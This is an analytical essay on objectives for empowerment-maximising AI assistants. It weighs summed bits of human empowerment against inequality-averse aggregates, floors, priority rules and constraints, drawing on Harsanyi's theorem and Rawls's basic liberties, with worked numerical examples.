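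This matters in practice because different assistants often handle different parts of life. A workplace assistant can maximise its share of the sum without any information about the staff's home lives, but it would need that information to maximise the aggregate. If Ana and Ben are equally empowered at work but Ana has 8 bits at home and Ben has 1, one more bit at work counts 128 times as much for Ben as for Ana. Few employees would want their employer's software to collect that information, but without it an assistant will sometimes give extra freedom at work to someone who already has plenty.

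### Whether Harsanyi's theorem supports the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave one of the best-known arguments for adding up welfare in the 1950s. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out the version for a fixed group of people and lotteries over what might happen to them. It has three premises. The overall ranking of lotteries must follow expected utility theory, scoring each lottery by the average score of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each individual's ranking must do the same. And if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it must be better overall. It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the sum of the individuals' utilities, once someone has chosen a suitable unit for each person.

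Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences, and Greaves points out that the theorem also works for what is better or worse for each person, but neither reading is about power. If everyone is better off with one good hospital than with a choice of three middling ones, the third premise ranks the good hospital higher. Summed empowerment ranks it lower, so it violates a premise meant to support it.

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem also come from how each person ranks risks, so a guaranteed outcome that is exactly as good as an even chance of two others has a utility halfway between theirs. For the theorem to produce a sum of bits, everyone would have to find 32 guaranteed options exactly as good as a coin toss between 1,024 options and one, because both average 5 bits. Most people would probably prefer the 32. If someone's utility is instead −1/N when they have N options, the coin toss is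 worth only about as much to them as two guaranteed options. If everyone has this utility function and the same weight, Harsanyi's sum ranks futures without risk exactly as the aggregate does with ξ = 1. The theorem can therefore support either objective, depending on how people rank gambles over their options.

A designer might try replacing "better for this person" with "gives this person more power". This fails if the person must act before learning the outcome of a chance event. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two buttons opens a door and which locks it. Someone who knows the wiring has 1 bit of influence over the door, whichever way the coin lands. Someone who must press a button before finding out has 0 bits, although under expected utility theory a gamble between two equally good situations is as good as either. The premises hold if the person always learns the outcome before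 acting and the designer scores each gamble by its average number of bits. But choosing that average assumes that the tenth bit is worth as much as the first, which is what the designer wanted to prove.

The most common criticism of Harsanyi is similar: his utility numbers may not measure well-being, in which case adding them is not utilitarianism. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark pressed it. Greaves replies that before decision theory nobody had a precise scale for well-being, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. This defence of Harsanyi is plausible, but it doesn't work for summed empowerment, because empowerment is measured in bits, which already have an exact scale unrelated to anyone's attitude to risk.

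Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi differently. They assume a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by a sum of utilities, and show that any observer who satisfies the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. Anyone applying this argument to empowerment would first have to assume a sum of bits, and would still have to justify giving everyone equal weight.

Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise. Suppose an assistant can give Ana and Ben 4 bits each, or toss a coin and give one of them 10 bits and the other none. If average bits measure what is good for each person, the coin toss is better for both, because each gets 5 bits on average instead of 4. The premise then requires the assistant to toss the coin, even though one of them is certain to end up with no choice.

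### The separateness of persons

The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who accepts a job with fewer choices to live in a city with more choices gets something in return. If an assistant takes away Ben's choices at work to give Ana more choices at home, Ben gets nothing. Summed empowerment adds bits across people in the same way that it adds them across the parts of one life. This makes the sum convenient, but it also means that the sum treats the two cases identically, so Rawls's objection applies to it.

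The objection still partly applies to the aggregate, which also lets other people's gains offset one person's loss, though it requires larger gains when the loser is badly off. Anyone who thinks some losses should never be offset this way needs a rule that limits those losses however much others gain.

Rawls (1981) sets out such a rule in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*. It guarantees everyone a list of basic liberties, including freedom of thought, political liberties, freedom of association and the integrity of the person. A government may limit one of these only for the sake of another basic liberty, so it may not, for example, deny a group the vote on the grounds that the group would block policies needed for economic growth. Rawls applies the rule even when the people who lose a liberty are the same people who would share the benefits, so it goes further than the separateness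 of persons requires.

### Hart's criticism of the "most extensive" liberty

Rawls originally came closer to requiring a maximum. His first principle of justice in 1971 gave each person an equal right to "the most extensive total system" of equal basic liberties. In a 1973 review, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how anyone could tell which system was the most extensive when liberties conflict. Rawls accepted that judging by extent works only in the simplest and least important cases, because it is purely quantitative and does not distinguish significant liberties from trivial ones. He replaced the phrase with "a fully adequate scheme".

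The rules of debate illustrate the difficulty. Suppose ten people hold a ten-minute meeting. With no rules, each can speak or stay silent in every minute, which gives each person 10 bits and the group 100. If a chair allots one minute to each person, the total falls to 10. Under a model that records only who spoke when, the chair causes a 90% loss, although without one nobody could follow the discussion. Rawls holds that such rules regulate free speech rather than restrict it, since people can still say what they like when their turn comes. A better model would record what listeners can understand, but its designer would have to know that the purpose of a meeting is for people to understand one another.

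Rawls gives two reasons for abandoning the idea of a maximum altogether. He thinks the basic liberties matter because people need them to develop and use two moral capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. His first reason is that nobody can say what it would mean to maximise these capacities. It would be absurd, for instance, to count how often people deliberately reaffirm their idea of a good life. This reason is weaker against empowerment, which has an exact definition.

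His other reason, which applies more directly, is that the two capacities are not all that matters in a life, because people also have particular ends and attachments. He thinks it would be "madness" to create extra situations that call for justice so that people act justly more often. An assistant that interrupted a family with 40 yes-or-no questions a day, and carried out every answer, could add as many as 40 bits a day to the sum, but the family might reasonably prefer that it settle most of the questions itself.

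### Protecting a person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham concede that the level of inequality aversion they require might seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person is entitled to decide some matters for themselves, however much others would gain by deciding instead. The aggregate reflects this idea by protecting each person's last bit of power.

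With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for the loss of somebody's last bit. But two such people can make up for it, since each only has to rise to slightly more than 2 bits. In general, *k* people who rise from 1 bit to *x* bits outweigh the loss if

k · ( 2^(−ξ) − 2^(−ξx) ) > 1 − 2^(−ξ)

The table shows the level that each of them has to exceed.

| People who gain, each starting with 1 bit | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 |
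|---|---|---|
| 1 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 2 | 2 bits | No level is enough |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | No level is enough |
| 4 | 1.42 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 1.15 bits | 1.26 bits |
| 100 | 1.01 bits | 1.02 bits |

Raising ξ increases the number of people who must gain to outweigh the loss, but if enough people gain, each gain can be small. When ξ is a whole number, the smallest group that can outweigh the loss has 2^ξ members, and each member needs only slightly more than 2 bits, however large ξ is.

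The protection also depends on the person losing the whole bit. If an assistant leaves them with 0.1 bits, perhaps by making their one switch very unreliable, one other person's rise from 1 bit to just over 3.9 outweighs the loss. The protection also covers only the last bit. If someone falls from 2 bits to 1, the sum of fractions grows by 1/4, and one other person's rise from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 outweighs that.

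A right usually protects a particular choice, such as whom to marry or whether to leave a country. A person's last bit of empowerment can come from any choice. A prisoner who can pick between two dinners still has that bit, so taking away every other choice does not trigger the protection. A person with 10 bits who loses the freedom to worship may lose only a small fraction of a bit.

### What each amendment costs

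The aggregate is one of several ways to amend the sum. Suppose an assistant has to choose one of four futures for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| Future | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total bits | Aggregate (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 | −0.32 |
| Guaranteed | 11 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0.00 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 1.68 |
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.42 |

The plain sum selects the concentrated future. Requiring at least 1 bit for everyone and then maximising the total selects the guaranteed future. The aggregate selects the mixed future, and a rule that always puts the worst-off person first selects the equal future.

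**Weights.** The smallest change is to multiply some people's bits by a weight before adding. This keeps additivity across parts of life and is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, but the designer has to defend each weight, and small differences between weights can change the outcome. If everyone else's bits have a weight of one, the assistant still chooses the concentrated future when Cleo's weight is below three, but it chooses the mixed future when her weight is between three and four, and the equal future when it is above four. Weights based on what people care about can also cause conflict. Rawls expects religious controversy, if not civil strife, in a society that gives more resources to people whose religion requires distant pilgrimages or magnificent cathedrals than to people with modest religious duties.

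**Inequality aversion.** The aggregate makes each person's weight depend on how much power they have instead of who they are. The designer picks one number, ξ, which determines the assistant's choice: the concentrated future below about 0.12, the mixed one between about 0.12 and 1.45, and the equal one above that. With ξ = 1, a small gain to someone with 20 bits counts about a millionth as much as the same gain to someone with none. With ξ = 0.1, it counts a quarter as much, which may be closer to what most people would accept.

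The designer also loses additivity and has to deal with how the aggregate treats births and deaths. One possible repair is to add up 1 − 2^(−ξI) for each person, which gives the same ranking for a fixed group. Each person then contributes between 0 and 1, so a death never raises the score. But this cap also means that 20 people with 1 bit each outrank ten people with 10 bits each. Under the plain sum, it would take 101 people with 1 bit each to outrank those ten.

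**Priority to the worst off.** Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe two extremes. Utilitarianism gives the worse-off no priority, while leximin gives them absolute priority by comparing the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off, and so on. In the example, leximin chooses the equal future over the mixed one, although Cleo gains only 1 bit and Ana and Ben each lose 2. It would make the same choice if a million people each had to give up 2 bits, or if Cleo gained only a hundredth of a bit. Leximin also depends on correctly identifying who is worst off, and the person who appears worst off may just be the one whose life the model describes least well.

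A middle position is harder to find than it seems. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden start from a principle many people would accept, that a tiny gain to each of many well-off people can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. They show that anyone who accepts this and also thinks that copying the whole population should not change how outcomes are ranked must give the worst-off full priority, however much everyone else loses.

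The aggregate's rankings do survive such copying, and it does not give full priority, so enough tiny gains must eventually outweigh a serious loss to one person. Suppose people with 10 bits each gain a hundredth of a bit, which is about seven more options on top of 1,024. Outweighing the loss of somebody's last bit takes 101 such people under the plain sum, about 74,000 with ξ = 1, and about 57 million with ξ = 2. For an assistant in one household, even ξ = 1 is therefore close to an absolute guarantee that gains this small won't outweigh that loss, but an assistant with a hundred million users has enough people to pass either threshold.

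**A floor for everyone.** A floor gives firmer protection, because no number of gains above it can justify pushing someone below it. But it gives no special protection to people just above it. In the guaranteed future, Ben and Cleo have exactly 1 bit each, although the mixed future would give both of them more and lower the total by only 1 bit. The designer also needs a rule for when the assistant can't bring everyone up to the floor. If the assistant minimises the number of people below a floor of 1 bit, it will raise ten people from 0.9 bits to 1 before it raises one person from 0.

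A floor could instead be a list of particular liberties, as in Rawls. This answers Hart's criticism and protects the choice to worship or to leave, which a floor set in bits cannot do. But someone has to write the list, and the assistant has to recognise its items in the world. Heitzig and Potham avoid lists of fundamental capabilities partly because they are difficult to compile. Rawls warns against making the list too long, since each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential liberties. A short list would also be easier for an assistant to follow.

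**A constraint instead of a goal.** Heitzig and Potham also suggest letting an assistant help its user in the ordinary way, as long as it does not reduce the group's power. In one version, it may take an action only if the expected long-run score is at least as high as if the group's power stayed at today's level permanently. The assistant would have no reason to keep producing options that nobody wants. It would also still work for its user, whereas the assistant that Yang and colleagues trained on the sum gave the user's interests no more weight than the bystander's.

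Suppose Ana and Ben now have 3 bits each and Cleo has 1, and the assistant works for Ana. Their aggregate is 0.42, so the constraint rules out the concentrated and guaranteed futures. The assistant then picks the mixed future because it gives Ana more than the other remaining one. A constraint on the total would not rule out any of the four futures, since they all exceed the present total of 7 bits. The assistant would then choose the concentrated future, and Cleo would lose her only bit.

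The weakness of a constraint is that its standard is the present situation. If Ben had started with 2 bits and Cleo with none, the aggregate would have been −0.46, and the assistant could have chosen the concentrated future, leaving Cleo with nothing. A stricter version that let no individual lose any bits would protect everyone's current position, even if it was unfairly strong. If Ana had started with 6 bits, this stricter version would have ruled out both the mixed and the equal future.

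Sometimes no action satisfies the constraint, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. If a flood is about to cut off a town, everyone will lose options whatever the assistant does. The designer could tell the assistant to minimise the loss in such cases, but it would then be maximising the aggregate in the emergencies where people have most to lose.
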